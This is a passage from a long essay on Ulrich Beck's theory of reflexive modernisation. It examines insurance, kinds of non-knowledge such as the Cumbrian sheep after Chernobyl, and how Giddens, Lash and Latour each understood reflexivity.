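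Regulators can correct both mistakes, and in places they have begun to, for instance by adding up exposure to pesticides that act on the body in the same way. Beck's point holds best for effects that nobody suspects yet, since setting a limit requires naming a substance and a harm. Gill thinks the usual method fails in principle for such effects, because an official who asks about all possible effects cannot know when to stop.

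### The insurance test

Insurance matters to Beck's theory because it was the main way industrial society made its side effects bearable. A worker who lost a hand received a pension, and the factory carried on. Beck and Lau say that insurance and organised bargaining between interests overcame the mass poverty of the nineteenth century, but they think these means are failing against the problems of the twenty-first. Beck also took up the argument of François Ewald, a French historian of the welfare state, that people can no longer rely on compensation for irreversible harms and have to take precautions against them.

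Beck therefore used insurance to test whether a risk belongs to the old kind or the new. His standard example was nuclear plants, which he wrote in 1986 "are not privately insured or insurable". The test is attractive because insurers risk their own money. If engineers call a plant safe but no insurer will cover it, the public has reason to question the engineers' assessment.

The sentence is factually wrong. American plants have carried private liability insurance since the 1950s, and since January 2024 each site has had to carry $500 million of it. If an accident costs more, all US reactor operators must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion.

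The size of these sums nevertheless supports Beck's argument. In December 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, clean-up and waste storage after the Fukushima accident at more than 15 trillion yen, or about $100 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the reactors. The private insurance on an American site would cover about half of one per cent of such a loss, and the common fund would bring the total to about a sixth. Nuclear plants are thus insurable only up to a limit far below the worst-case loss, and beyond it the public has to pay or the victims go uncompensated. Beck would have been right to say that they are not *fully* insurable.

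The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele objected that large losses are not in themselves a problem for insurers, who can raise the premium. Gill accepts this but argues that the difficulty lies in estimating the risk. The basic premium is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. If a workshop has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in any year and the average fire costs €2 million, the insurer has to charge €2,000 a year, plus its own costs. If the average fire costs ten times as much, the insurer charges ten times as much. But when nobody can estimate either number, the insurer cannot calculate the premium. Insurers deal with this by offering short contracts and excluding harms that science cannot yet foresee. Gill adds that a pollution tax has the same problem, because a government that does not know the damage can only set the rate by political decision.

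His version of the test is better than Beck's, but it still does not separate old hazards from new ones. Insurers have long excluded war from ordinary policies, and war is much older than industry. Asbestos fits Beck's description of a modern hazard very closely, since the fibres are invisible and the cancers appear decades later. Yet for much of the twentieth century, insurers covered the companies that made and used it, although nobody had calculated the potential losses. The claims helped to bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

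Whether private insurance is available depends on what insurers know, what they wrongly believe, how much capital they have and how much of the loss the state agrees to cover. Insurers have money at stake, so their refusal to cover a hazard is good evidence that they find it hard to price. But they also insured asbestos, which shows that a hazard can be insured without being under control, and so the existence of insurance is poor evidence of safety.

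### Authority lost without a fight

Beck's fourth premise needs a mechanism, because institutions can handle harms badly for a long time without losing authority. In the London lecture, Beck's mechanism is the promise of safety. When a food scare breaks out, a minister feeds hamburgers to his children in front of the cameras to prove that beef is absolutely safe. Every later case of illness then breaks the government's promise. Science, business and politics turn, in Beck's phrase, from "trustee to suspect", as the public begins to regard them as a source of the danger they are supposed to manage.

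Gill describes a quieter mechanism in administration. Environmental law often requires officials to follow the current state of science and technology. When scientists disagree, their dispute enters the permit procedure almost unfiltered, and because much of the file is open to the public, anyone can see that the decision could have gone the other way. Officials still make the decision, but fewer people believe that they had to decide as they did.

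Beck listed the forces that were once expected to overthrow or redeem modern society, including the proletariat, communism, nationalism and a new intelligentsia. He thought that all of them had failed, and that only modernity itself could still change modern society.

But modernisation did have opponents. Environmental groups commissioned their own studies, lawyers used the new rights to information, and journalists watched for the minister's next mistake. Without them, the broken promise might have passed without comment. Beck can fairly reply that the movements did not cause the fallout or the sick cattle, and that they could not have shaken confidence in the authorities if the authorities had been right. But that makes the side effects one cause among several, so the claim that modernisation undercuts itself "without any opponent" should be weakened to "without an opponent strong enough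 to have done it alone".

Beck's own later work raises a second objection. He observed that people who feel threatened by dangers they cannot calculate rely on the state more than ever, and that governments had limited civil liberties in the name of protection from terrorism. He warned that critics who complain about a weak and incompetent state may help to build an authoritarian one. An institution can therefore gain powers while losing the public's trust, so premise 4 is true if authority means being believed but often false if it means being obeyed.

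### Does the danger do the work?

Gill's rejection of Beck's "objective counterforce of danger" bears on this premise. If hazards do not by themselves make people respond, they also do not by themselves discredit the authorities. Gill attributes the similar environmental policies of the rich countries to similar social changes, international coordination and countries copying one another. He also suggests that, as religious and national loyalties faded, people needed new common tasks, and that protecting nature was a convenient one.

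Beck accepts that events matter. He counts accidents that refuted earlier assurances of safety among the things that undermined the authority of science. He rejects only the idea that danger is enough on its own.

He then reverses the idea of organised irresponsibility. In his view, modern societies face so much uncertainty because people have begun to demand responsibility for the environment and have tried to organise it. People see a lack of responsibility because they already hold this higher standard. In many nineteenth-century factory towns, most residents accepted the smoke as a condition of having work, and nobody thought a company had a duty not to poison the river.

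The two German cases fit Gill's account surprisingly well. The dust in Altenstadt was the visible kind that factories had given off for generations, but now a prosecutor took the owners to court. The suit against the carmakers depended on a climate law that had set limits for the whole country. Until parliament accepted a national responsibility, there was no carbon budget to divide, so nobody could complain of a failure to divide it.

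Beck would answer that the demands rose for a reason. He liked to tell of a British colleague who asked him whether the risk society wasn't a German preoccupation, a worry for people with security and money to spare. A couple of months later, the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, broke out in Britain. The story shows that a hazard can surprise people who were not looking for one.

In the same lecture, though, Beck said that it does not matter whether the world is objectively safer than before, because people who anticipate a disaster feel compelled to act anyway. If so, their expectation moves them to act, and the danger matters only as far as it shapes that expectation. This is close to Gill's position and hard to reconcile with the "objective counterforce" of 1988.

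Evidence could decide between the two accounts. If Beck is right, complaints about irresponsibility should follow the harm and appear earliest where it is worst. If Gill is right, they should follow education, prosperity and legal rights, and appear earliest where people expect most, even if those people are fairly safe. Gill's examples from the communist and newly industrialising countries, where large hazards prompted little public debate, support his view. His view leaves the physical half of Beck's argument intact, because people are exposed to hazards even when they ignore them.

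### Is it success?

Some of Beck's best-known examples look like plain failures. The operators at Chernobyl lost control of the reactor, and British officials misjudged the danger from infected cattle. Critics could say that such cases show a need for better engineers and more honest ministers rather than a new theory of modernity.

The carmakers are a better example of Beck's conclusion. Their engines worked, their customers were satisfied, and they complied with the regulations, which is why the court found them not liable. The invented town is similar, since four law-abiding factories make its residents ill. More competence would not have helped in either case, because everybody had done what the rules required. An accident supports Beck's conclusion only indirectly, when a technology has spread so widely that even rare mistakes affect a continent.

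### What modernisation undercuts

A society cannot undercut everything about itself and remain modern, so Beck had to say which parts give way. Beck and Lau distinguish basic principles from basic institutions. Basic principles are lasting demands, such as that people give reasons for their decisions, that citizens count as equals, that adults earn their living by paid work, and that there be a state. Basic institutions are the arrangements that meet these demands in a particular period. The nation state, for example, is one possible way of having a state.

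Beck and his colleagues expect the principles of modernity to grow stronger as modernisation continues, and they think this undermines its institutions. For example, when the idea of equality unsettled the industrial family, that form of family lost its justification and the principle of equality grew stronger. They expect such changes to come in bursts.

Habermas had offered two readings of the theory. On the radical reading, modern principles destroy themselves when applied to themselves. On the other, they destroy only the institutions that had embodied them. Beck and Lau chose the second, which makes their claim much more modest than the phrase "modernity undercuts itself" suggests. It is also more consistent, since any argument that giving reasons has failed must itself give reasons.

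Beck and Lau's own example is the line between nature and society. Modern institutions need such a line because people can be held responsible for human events but not for natural ones. In first modernity, scientists drew it. Beck and Lau thought that second modernity would have several competing lines with different justifications. In 2005 they asked how anybody was to decide when it was no longer clear whether climate change was man-made or natural.

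That example is out of date, because climate scientists have since established that people are causing the warming. On this point they have redrawn the line between nature and society, more firmly than before. Yet the carmakers case shows that institutions are still in difficulty, because a court can accept that humanity is responsible and still have no rule for deciding which people are. The problem is more one of dividing responsibility among many contributors than of separating nature from society, so the invented town is a better model for it than an uncertain boundary.

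A further weakness is that sociologists can wait to see what survives, then call that a principle and the rest institutions. Gill lists science, law, the economy and national politics as basic institutions and sees no serious sign that any of them is giving way, although people take them less seriously than they used to. Beck and Lau's list includes the nuclear family and the standard job, which have plainly declined. Much of the disagreement about whether there has been a break comes from using different lists.

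### Four kinds of change

In the footnote that mentions the philosophers of science, Beck and Lau list four ways basic institutions change. They exclude ordinary developments such as population trends or the streamlining of organisations, which leave the institutions intact.

| Kind of change | Example | What people intended |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of simple modernisation | New technological hazards | Useful products, not hazards |
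| Modernisation that catches up with areas it had spared | Equality and paid work for women unsettle the nuclear family | Often equality itself |
| Reflection on the foundations of rationality | Philosophers of science examine what scientific claims rest on | Better understanding of science |
| Several competing versions of a basic distinction | Different lines between life and death, or health and illness | Usually a solution to a practical problem |

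The four premises describe the first kind well and the others only in part. Married women's employment, for example, was easy to see, and no exposure limit or insurance formula had missed it. The family changed because a modern principle reached it, an explanation that needs premise 1 and a version of premise 4 but hardly uses premises 2 and 3. Beck thus had two arguments for one conclusion. The first is that unnoticed harms get past the rules, and the second is that modern principles spread to places from which industrial society had excluded them. The evidence about courts and insurers supports only the first, and refuting that argument would not affect the second.

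The third kind is a problem for Beck because he had contrasted reflexivity with reflection, and here reflection itself causes change. One solution is to treat philosophy of science as another case of "more knowledge", with the loss of scientific authority as its side effect. Reflexivity then includes the unplanned effects of reflection. But Beck can then no longer say that societies change through side effects *rather than* through thought, because thought has side effects too.

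The other solution is to remove the third kind from the list, and Gill gives some reason to think that little would be lost. He judges that philosophers' debates did much less to expose scientific uncertainty than rival experts, new findings and accidents did. But rival experts also reflect, and they do so to prove somebody wrong. Removing the philosophers would still leave deliberate criticism among the causes of the change, so the first solution is better, even though it weakens Beck's original contrast.

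## What "unseen" means: kinds of non-knowledge and who lacks the knowledge

Beck's second premise is that side effects build up outside the view of the institutions that cause them, but other people may still see them. Those who live with an effect may find it obvious long before a ministry does. Beck took up the question of who sees what in the 1990s, in the essay "Knowledge or Unawareness?", which he included in *World Risk Society* (1999). He argued that reflexive modernisation works mainly through what people do not know, which for him included knowledge they pass on selectively, things they refuse to find out and things they cannot find out. His German word was *Nichtwissen*, which has been translated as "unawareness", "non-knowing" and "non-knowledge". "Unawareness" is the least suitable, since people are often aware of what they do not know.

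In *The politics of non-knowing* (2012), Beck and the sociologist Peter Wehling treated non-knowledge as a source of political conflict in its own right. They began with the financial crisis, in which people who had flaunted their expertise turned out not to understand the products they had been trading. In *Risk as zombie category* (2016), the sociologist Matthias Gross argues that Beck turned to non-knowledge late and should have taken it further, because it could have replaced his notion of risk. To call something a risk, one must already have some idea of what might happen.

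### Four kinds of non-knowledge

In his chapter in Bohle, Pohl and Blümel's *Risiko* (2014), Wehling classifies non-knowledge by whether people know that they lack the knowledge, whether they could have had it if they had wanted it or tried harder, and how long the gap will last. These are matters of degree, but four cases recur in disputes about technology.

The simplest kind of non-knowledge is a known gap. An engineer who takes over a derelict factory site without records knows that the soil may contain poisons, but not which ones. She can narrow the gap by drilling boreholes.

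Selective ignorance arises when people investigate some things and not others. In the 1950s a German company sold the sleeping pill thalidomide as especially safe because people could not use it to kill themselves, as they could with older pills. The drug caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Wehling argues that concentrating research on the faults of an older product can create blind spots. The extreme form is wilful ignorance, when somebody suspects a harm and decides not to investigate.

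An unknown unknown is a gap that nobody has noticed. When companies began producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930, researchers checked whether they were poisonous or flammable. Nobody considered that the gases might damage the upper atmosphere. Scientists first raised that possibility in the 1970s, which made the gap a known one, and measurements confirmed the damage about ten years later.

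Finally, some things cannot be known, sometimes because finding out would take too much work. Industry has made and used about 100,000 chemicals, which form about five billion pairs, and two chemicals can act together in ways that neither does alone. Laboratories testing a million pairs a year would need 5,000 years to test them all, before testing any combination of three. Wengenroth (2012), in *Die reflexive Modernisierung des Wissens*, uses the double pendulum as an example where more work would not help. One pendulum hangs from the end of another, and both obey exact laws of motion, but nobody can predict their movements for long because the smallest error in measuring their starting position grows very quickly.

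The chemicals also illustrate what the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz called "science-based ignorance", meaning ignorance of things that exist only because people made them. Ravetz claimed that such ignorance grows faster than knowledge. Nobody can measure ignorance in general, but the arithmetic supports his claim in this case, because a new chemical gives toxicologists one more substance to study and 100,000 more pairs.

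People often disagree about which kind of non-knowledge they are dealing with, partly because the answer can decide who pays. A company facing claims from injured customers will say that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while the customers' lawyers will say that the company did not look for it.

If a manufacturer avoids testing a product, its effects are "unseen" only because somebody chose not to look, and a conscientious inspector could find them. Only unknown unknowns fully fit Beck's definition of reflexivity as a self-confrontation that nobody notices at first. Beck treated all four kinds as non-knowledge, which let him find many more examples for his claim but made it less definite.

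### Three weeks and twenty-six years

Brian Wynne's study of the Cumbrian sheep farmers shows how different kinds of non-knowledge can combine in one case. Thunderstorms brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the British uplands in early May 1986, and the government said there was no danger to health. On 13 May, officials found lamb in Cumbria with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the legal limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the ministry of agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

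The three-week forecast was based on how quickly lambs excrete caesium. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that the concentration in their meat halves about every twelve days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would therefore fall to the limit in a week and to about 450 in three weeks. Even a lamb at 3,300 would have been fit for sale by then.

This calculation is correct only if the lamb stops taking in caesium. The scientists expected that it would, because they knew lowland soils, where caesium binds to clay and plant roots cannot absorb it. Upland soils are acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them. The grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and the caesium returned to the soil and from there to the next year's grass. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, a later overview of the upland research, confirms that the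 ministry's advice was based on clay-rich lowland soils.

Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), adds that researchers had studied upland soils before, but only for physical properties such as erosion, not for the chemical mobility of caesium. The gap in knowledge was therefore selective, since they could have asked about caesium's mobility earlier. But the officials who made the forecast believed they had the answer, so for them the gap was an unknown unknown.

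In July the ministry indefinitely extended the ban, which was supposed to last three weeks. Nisbet counts about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, roughly a fifth of the British flock, under the first restrictions, while Wynne gives a lower figure of over 4,000 farms. The restricted area shrank over the years, but the last restrictions ended only on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the ban began.

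By 1988 the ministry had become more careful. According to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates, the government told the House of Lords that its officials had avoided premature predictions. It also rejected a landowners' report for relying on a study of American soils very unlike British upland peat, the same mistake the ministry had made two years earlier.

Even the end of the restrictions depended on what officials chose to measure. For two decades they had kept the limit per kilogram of meat, which suited an emergency, without asking whether it still made sense. They then calculated the yearly radiation dose a person would receive from eating this lamb. According to Nisbet, the average was below 0.09 millisieverts and the highest estimate 0.21, against a reference level of 1. The Food Standards Agency concluded that the controls were disproportionate to the very low risk.

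### What the farmers knew

The farmers did not know how caesium behaves in peat either, but they knew a great deal about sheep and hill farms, and this let them see consequences of the official measures that the scientists missed.

In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on them to compare the results. The farmers warned that their sheep were used to roaming open fells and would lose condition behind fences. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell, although hill farms did not have enough grass to feed them. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

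Wynne found that the farmers resented the scientists' certainty more than their mistakes. People whose living depends on weather, disease and lamb prices are used to not knowing what will happen. When one scientist finally admitted that he did not know something, a farmers' union representative said that "perhaps there's hope for the future!" (quoted in *The Golem at Large*, in the chapter *The science of the lambs*).

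Another of Wynne's examples better shows lay people seeing an effect before experts do. In an essay that appeared in Spanish as *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (2004), he describes how people living near Sellafield said in the 1970s that too many local children had leukaemia. The plant's operators and the health authorities dismissed this, and the authorities refused to give statistics to a researcher hired by environmental groups. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess but could not establish a cause, so it did not prove that the plant was responsible. Later accounts usually credited the inquiry with the discovery.

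Wynne uses these cases to criticise Beck. He thinks Beck treats risks too much as given physical facts, which grow until the authorities can no longer manage them, and treats scientists and officials as the people who matter. In Beck's account, ordinary people appear late, when they feel betrayed and withdraw their trust. Wynne doubts that they had ever trusted the experts so completely. They depended on the experts, and people who depend on an institution often keep their doubts to themselves. He cites research showing that many Britons distrusted the nuclear industry well before the protests of the 1970s.

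If Wynne is right, Beck's account of lost trust starts in the wrong place, but the premise about unseen effects becomes stronger. Institutions can overlook an effect even when people nearby have noticed it and are trying to tell them. The premise should therefore refer to effects that the responsible institutions do not see, even if others do.

Durant (2008) objects that Wynne's work portrays lay people as reflective and experts as unreflective, which creates a new gap between them. The Cumbrian evidence partly supports this objection, because Nisbet reports that the farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly about what they did not know.

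Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), re-examine the sheep case by distinguishing contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactive expertise, which is enough to discuss that work with the people who do it. On this view, the hill farmers were uncertified experts on sheep, and officials should have consulted them for that reason. This does not mean that any member of the public would have been as useful, or that the farmers' views on the source of the caesium deserved as much weight as their views on fences.

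### How scientists disagree about ignorance

Experts also differ among themselves about what they do not know. *Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics* (Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues, 2010) compares two German controversies, over genetically modified crops and over radiation from mobile phones. The researchers conducted 67 interviews between 2004 and 2007 with experts from government bodies, companies, campaign groups and public research institutes. They also analysed scientific papers and textbooks. In both controversies, more than half of the experts' arguments referred in some way to what people did not know.

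They distinguished three scientific "cultures" of non-knowledge, each with its own way of reacting to a surprising result.

| Culture | Typical field | What a surprise means | What researchers admit not knowing | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-oriented | Molecular biology | The experiment was not under control | Known gaps that more research will close | Conditions outside the laboratory |
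| Complexity-oriented | Ecology, epidemiology | They have not fully understood the system | Unknown unknowns and lasting uncertainty | Firm evidence and reliable predictions |
| Single-case-oriented | Medical practice | This case is different | Whether general knowledge fits this patient | Patterns across many cases |

The three cultures do not correspond exactly to academic disciplines or political camps. In 2005, Greenpeace and the Öko-Institut, an independent research institute close to the environmental movement, held a conference on epigenetics, the study of how cells regulate their genes. The speakers were mostly established biologists. The organisers used basic research in molecular biology to argue that genetic engineers understood less about modified plants than they claimed.

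In the dispute over phones, the Swedish cancer specialist Lennart Hardell and his colleagues reported a link between long-term use and a certain kind of brain tumour. Some critics made the control-oriented objection that nobody knew of a mechanism by which phones could cause tumours. Others criticised the statistics, especially Hardell's analysis of subgroups, such as people who held the phone on the same side as the tumour. Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups for an effect that does not exist, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

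Böschen and colleagues regard all three cultures as equally valid in general and want regulators to give them equal recognition. This is sensible advice about whom to consult, but one side may still be right in a particular dispute. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more.

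They also argue that when tests find no harm from a modified plant, it is as reasonable to conclude that the harm has escaped notice as that the plant is safe. Which conclusion is more reasonable depends on how hard people have looked, and for what. If researchers give a substance to 300 animals and none develops a particular illness, they can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about one animal in a hundred. With 3,000 animals, the figure is one in a thousand. But the calculation covers only the illness they looked for.

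European law on modified crops reflects this difference. After a crop goes on sale, companies must test specific suspicions, which deals with known gaps, and must also carry out "general surveillance" for effects that nobody expected. Surveillance is much harder because nobody can say in advance where to look, for how long, or what counts as unusual. Some chemists therefore suggest judging a substance by how long it lasts and how far it spreads. A chemical that breaks down in a day has little time to cause unforeseen harm, whereas CFCs last for decades and reach the whole atmosphere. Regulators who used this test would be acting on non-knowledge, which Gill considers the most recent stage of environmental policy.

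### Asserting what nobody sees

Suppose a sociologist says, "This factory is poisoning the river, and nobody knows it." If she knows about the poisoning, she is wrong that nobody does. Beck's claim that modernisation undermines itself unseen seems to involve the same contradiction.

Gill's realist answer was to assume only that unnoticed effects can exist, without naming any. Past experience makes it very likely that some exist now, especially from substances that last a long time and spread widely. But it does not show that these effects are serious enough to change a society.

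Gill was answering the view of Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist who described society as made up of communication. For Luhmann, the contradiction does not arise, and sociologists should study how people attribute harms to decisions. The same power station is a risk to the company that decided to build it and a danger to the neighbours, who had no say. Critics of Beck who share this outlook complain that he switches between treating risks as physical facts and treating them as products of public debate. Some suggest that "risk society" describes a change in how modern societies understand themselves rather than a new reality that technology has created.

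Beck considered the choice between realism and constructivism a practical one. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* he described risk as "existent and non-existent", because it is the anticipation of a catastrophe and not the catastrophe itself. This definition helps him more than he seems to have realised. An anticipation exists only if someone has it, so a risk in this sense cannot be unseen. Much of the confusion disappears if one says that effects may be unseen and that risks are how people interpret them.

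Explaining the sheep case requires both halves of this distinction. Caesium passed from the peat into the lambs while officials believed that it could not, and a theory limited to communication cannot explain why their forecast failed. But the soil alone does not explain why officials treated the lamb as a problem for 26 years and then stopped, which also depended on how they defined the harm.

The safest way to avoid the contradiction is to use the past tense, as with the coal fires of the nineteenth century. One can also say in the present tense that officials do not see something farmers or residents do, but the residents may be wrong, as people who feared brain tumours from phones apparently were.

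However, looking back favours effects that have had time to come to light. Suppose industry had introduced ten technologies with a hidden harm in every decade since 1900, and each harm took forty years to emerge. A historian counting in 2026 would find ten cases for each decade up to the 1970s, fewer for the 1980s and none after that. The record would look the same if industry had stopped causing hidden harms in 1986. History can therefore show that societies have changed themselves unseen, but not that they are doing so now, or more often than before. Applied to the present, Beck's claim is a forecast whose accuracy depends on how many of today's technologies turn out to resemble CFCs rather than mobile phones.

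## Reflexivity as knowledge in Giddens, Lash and Latour

Beck found reflexivity in effects that people do not yet know about. Readers often group him with writers who used the word for something people do know, which is reflection by Beck's 1993 definition. For Anthony Giddens, reflexivity means that knowledge about social life keeps changing that life. Scott Lash asked who gets this knowledge and in what form. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, used the word for people's discovery that they cannot control the results of what they do.

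### Giddens and the revision of practices

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens starts from the ability of all people to keep track of what they are doing and why. He argues that people in traditional societies used this ability mainly to interpret inherited custom. Modern people may also keep a custom, but they have to justify it with knowledge that does not come from the custom. Modern reflexivity means that "social practices are constantly examined and reformed in the light of incoming information". Because the information is about these practices, people who act on it change the practices it described.

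Giddens gives marriage as one example. Couples who marry today know that divorce is common, so some make an agreement about property. If enough couples do this, marriage itself changes, and the sociologists who published the divorce figures have to study it again. Economists developed terms such as "capital" and "investment" to describe the new markets of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and savers and companies now use these terms to run their affairs. Suicide statistics depend on coroners' verdicts, and Giddens thinks a coroner may well have read Émile Durkheim, who founded the sociology of suicide on such statistics.

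The marriage example is weaker than it looks because Giddens says only that knowing the divorce rate "might" affect the decision to marry, and people can know a statistic without applying it to themselves. Coroners and economists are better examples because applying such knowledge is part of their job.

Giddens concludes that more knowledge about society does not give people more control over it, and he names four obstacles. Powerful people get hold of the knowledge more easily and use it for their own ends. Knowledge cannot settle what people ought to value. Actions have unintended consequences. Finally, the knowledge changes the society it describes, which he calls reflexivity. Because he lists unintended consequences separately, his reflexivity cannot be the same as Beck's, which consists of such consequences. Giddens does link reflexivity to unintended consequences, arguing that they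 will not dwindle as knowledge improves, because society keeps changing in response to that knowledge.

Beck could accept this and still object that it leaves out half of his subject. Giddens allows that more knowledge may well bring more control over the physical world. But Beck's hazards are largely physical, and untested combinations of industrial chemicals suggest that research and industry can add to what people do not know about the physical world too. Giddens also recognises that people can be in danger without knowing it, so his account has room for what Beck described, but he does not call it reflexivity.

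The two also differ over experts. Giddens's chapter in *Reflexive Modernization* (1994) contrasts them with the guardians of tradition. According to Salas Cuéllar (2015), in *Tres tesis sobre la modernidad reflexiva*, only the guardian could interpret a tradition's truth, and lay people did not contradict him, whereas experts work by methodical doubt. Lay people must still rely on experts. Giddens defines trust in a technical system as faith in principles one does not understand, as when a passenger boards an aircraft. Caetano (2014) notes in *Reflexivity and social change* that Beck, by contrast, associates reflexivity with some mistrust of such systems.

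### Lash and unequal access

Lash agreed that people in late modernity depend less on inherited class and family roles. In his 1994 chapter, he added that they depend instead on networks of information and communication. Access to these networks determines who can lead a reflexive life, so a person's chances depend less on access to capital than on access to information. Lash spoke of winners and losers of reflexivity. A software developer whose colleagues share what they know can adapt when the industry changes. A cleaner on short contracts, with no colleagues to ask, may have to make choices just as often with much less information.

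Lash also thought that Beck and Giddens had made reflexivity too intellectual. People come to understand their lives through images, music and stories as well as arguments, and he called this aesthetic reflexivity. His third concern was community, and he described "reflexive communities" that people join by choice, that can stretch over great distances, and whose members keep asking what the community is for.

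Beck's own example of the minister who fed his children hamburgers supports the point about images, since the minister offered the public a picture rather than an argument. On winners and losers, Beck could reply that access to information decides who can respond to a hazard, but often not who is exposed to it. Rich, well-informed people also ate contaminated food after Chernobyl. Lash's losers lack a capacity that others have, whereas a society can be thoroughly reflexive in Beck's sense even if nobody in it has gained that capacity.

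Lash later moved closer to Beck. His foreword to Beck and Beck-Gernsheim's *Individualization* (2002) takes up Beck's contrast between reflex and reflection. Lash writes that people in first modernity could stand back and plan a life, but people in second modernity have to decide so fast that their choices resemble reflexes. He calls this "non-linear". In his usage, a linear system has a single equilibrium that only an outside force can disturb, while a non-linear system changes through its own feedback. In second modernity, that feedback passes through individuals. His essay *Reflexivity as Non-Linearity* (2003) extends the idea to socio-technical systems.

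Mathematicians use "non-linear" differently. A debt that grows by compound interest is a linear system that never settles, while a thermostat that switches the heating fully on or off is non-linear and keeps returning the room to the same temperature. But the idea of change from within does not depend on the term. Suppose a village school needs 40 pupils to stay open and has 44. Five families separately choose a better school in town, the village school closes, and other parents start to move away. No outside shock was needed, and none of the five families wanted the school to close.

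The village school fits Beck's definition well, since the families' choices produce an effect that none of them intended or foresaw. The hurried individual fits it less well, because someone who chooses quickly still chooses, whereas Beck's reflex happens to a society without anyone deciding on it. Lash also insists that what happens in second modernity is "not non-knowledge or anti-reason" but a more precarious kind of knowledge. This is an odd claim to find at the front of a book by Beck, who put so much weight on non-knowledge.

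### The replies of 1994

Beck, Giddens and Lash ended their joint book by replying to one another. In his reply, Beck writes that as societies modernise, people "acquire the ability to reflect on the social conditions of their existence" and so to change them, which sounds more like Giddens than Beck. Adkins (2003), in *Reflexivity*, an article on gender, quotes the sentence as Beck's position, but Beck used it as a starting point and went on to ask who does the reflecting, by what means and with what result. The three answer these questions so differently that the sentence describes little more common ground than the book's title does.

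| | Giddens | Lash | Beck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reflexive | Individuals and institutions | Individuals and communities, within information networks | Industrial society as a whole |
| What drives the change | Knowledge that people apply to their own practices | Information, images and shared meanings | Side effects and non-knowledge |
| What results | People leave inherited ties and form new ones | Everyday life becomes more aesthetic, and new communities form | Hazards that nobody chose, and individualisation |

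Giddens preferred the term "institutional reflexivity" to the book's title, "reflexive modernisation", which suggested to him that modernity was moving in a clear direction, towards completion. This is a fair criticism of a theory that divides history into a first and a second modernity. Beck could answer that he predicted the end of certain institutions without saying what would replace them.

Lash replied that Beck and Giddens both expected too much from formal institutions and expert debate, and too little from the shared background that lets people make sense of anything. As a criticism of Beck, this comes close to Wynne's complaint that ordinary people appear late in Beck's account.

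Beck returned to the disagreement over reflexive modernisation in "Knowledge or Unawareness?", in *World Risk Society*. He put Giddens and Lash on the side of knowledge and himself on the side of unawareness. The division is accurate, but it makes the two sides look like rivals when they often describe successive parts of one process. For example, couples who revise their idea of marriage after reading about divorce are reflecting, and the change in marriage that results from thousands of such decisions is a side effect.

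### Latour and the end of mastery

Latour commented on Beck's research programme in "Is Re-modernization Occurring – And If So, How to Prove It?" (2003). He took "reflexive" to mean a sharper awareness that mastery is impossible, and warned readers against taking it to mean that modern people had become more conscious of what they do and therefore more in control of it.

His argument concerns what modern institutions leave out. Suppose a company clears a forested hillside to build a road. Its budget covers asphalt and wages, and the engineers treat the flooding downstream as somebody else's responsibility. They can do so until the flood washes away the road, or until the people downstream come to the planning meeting. Change comes when so many excluded consequences return that nobody can go on pretending that an action's effects stop at the limits of its plan.

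Latour's reading excludes the optimistic reading, in which society learns about its problems and then solves them, and Beck would have welcomed that exclusion. But awareness that mastery is impossible is still awareness, so by Beck's 1993 test it counts as reflection, though of a humbler kind than usual.

The sheep restrictions in Cumbria show the difference. For Beck, the self-confrontation had begun by the time the ministry announced its three-week ban. By Latour's definition, the ministry became reflexive only years later, when its officials no longer believed they had the problem under control and had learned to avoid premature predictions.

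Latour also doubted that the two modernities were as different as Beck supposed. In *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991) he had argued that modern people always mixed nature and society in practice while keeping them apart in theory. Beck's new epoch might therefore be a new description of what modern people had always done. Beck and Lau's answer to Münch would also apply to this argument, since it concerns how the earlier institutions worked as well as what people believed about them.

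### Four readings of a drug warning

An invented example can show what each of the four accounts leaves out. Suppose a million people take a new painkiller every day. It spares the stomach, which older painkillers damage, but raises each user's risk of a heart attack by a fifth. Among the 200,000 users who already have heart disease, the number who have a heart attack each year rises from 15 per thousand to 18. Among the other 800,000, it rises from 2.5 to 3. Across all users, the rate rises from 5 to 6, which means 1,000 additional heart attacks a year.

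Before the drug went on sale, the company tested it for a year on 3,000 typical patients and compared them with 3,000 others. It could expect about 18 heart attacks among the patients taking the drug and 15 among the others, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Years later, researchers compared the records of 400,000 users with those of 400,000 similar non-users. They found about 2,400 heart attacks among users and 2,000 among non-users, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The regulator issued a warning, and doctors moved the heart patients to an older painkiller.

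Beck's account is strongest on the years before anyone compared the records. The drug relieves pain well, so many people take it, and a small increase in risk adds up to 1,000 heart attacks a year. The courts also fail to address the harm. Of every six heart attacks among users, five would have happened anyway, so no single patient can show that the drug was probably to blame. A court that requires such proof will dismiss every claim. However, Beck's stricter definition of 1994 excludes problems that existing authorities can solve, and here a regulator found the harm and acted on it. Only the failure of the courts would clearly meet that definition. Beck's account of unseen effects also doesn't explain why the researchers compared the records.

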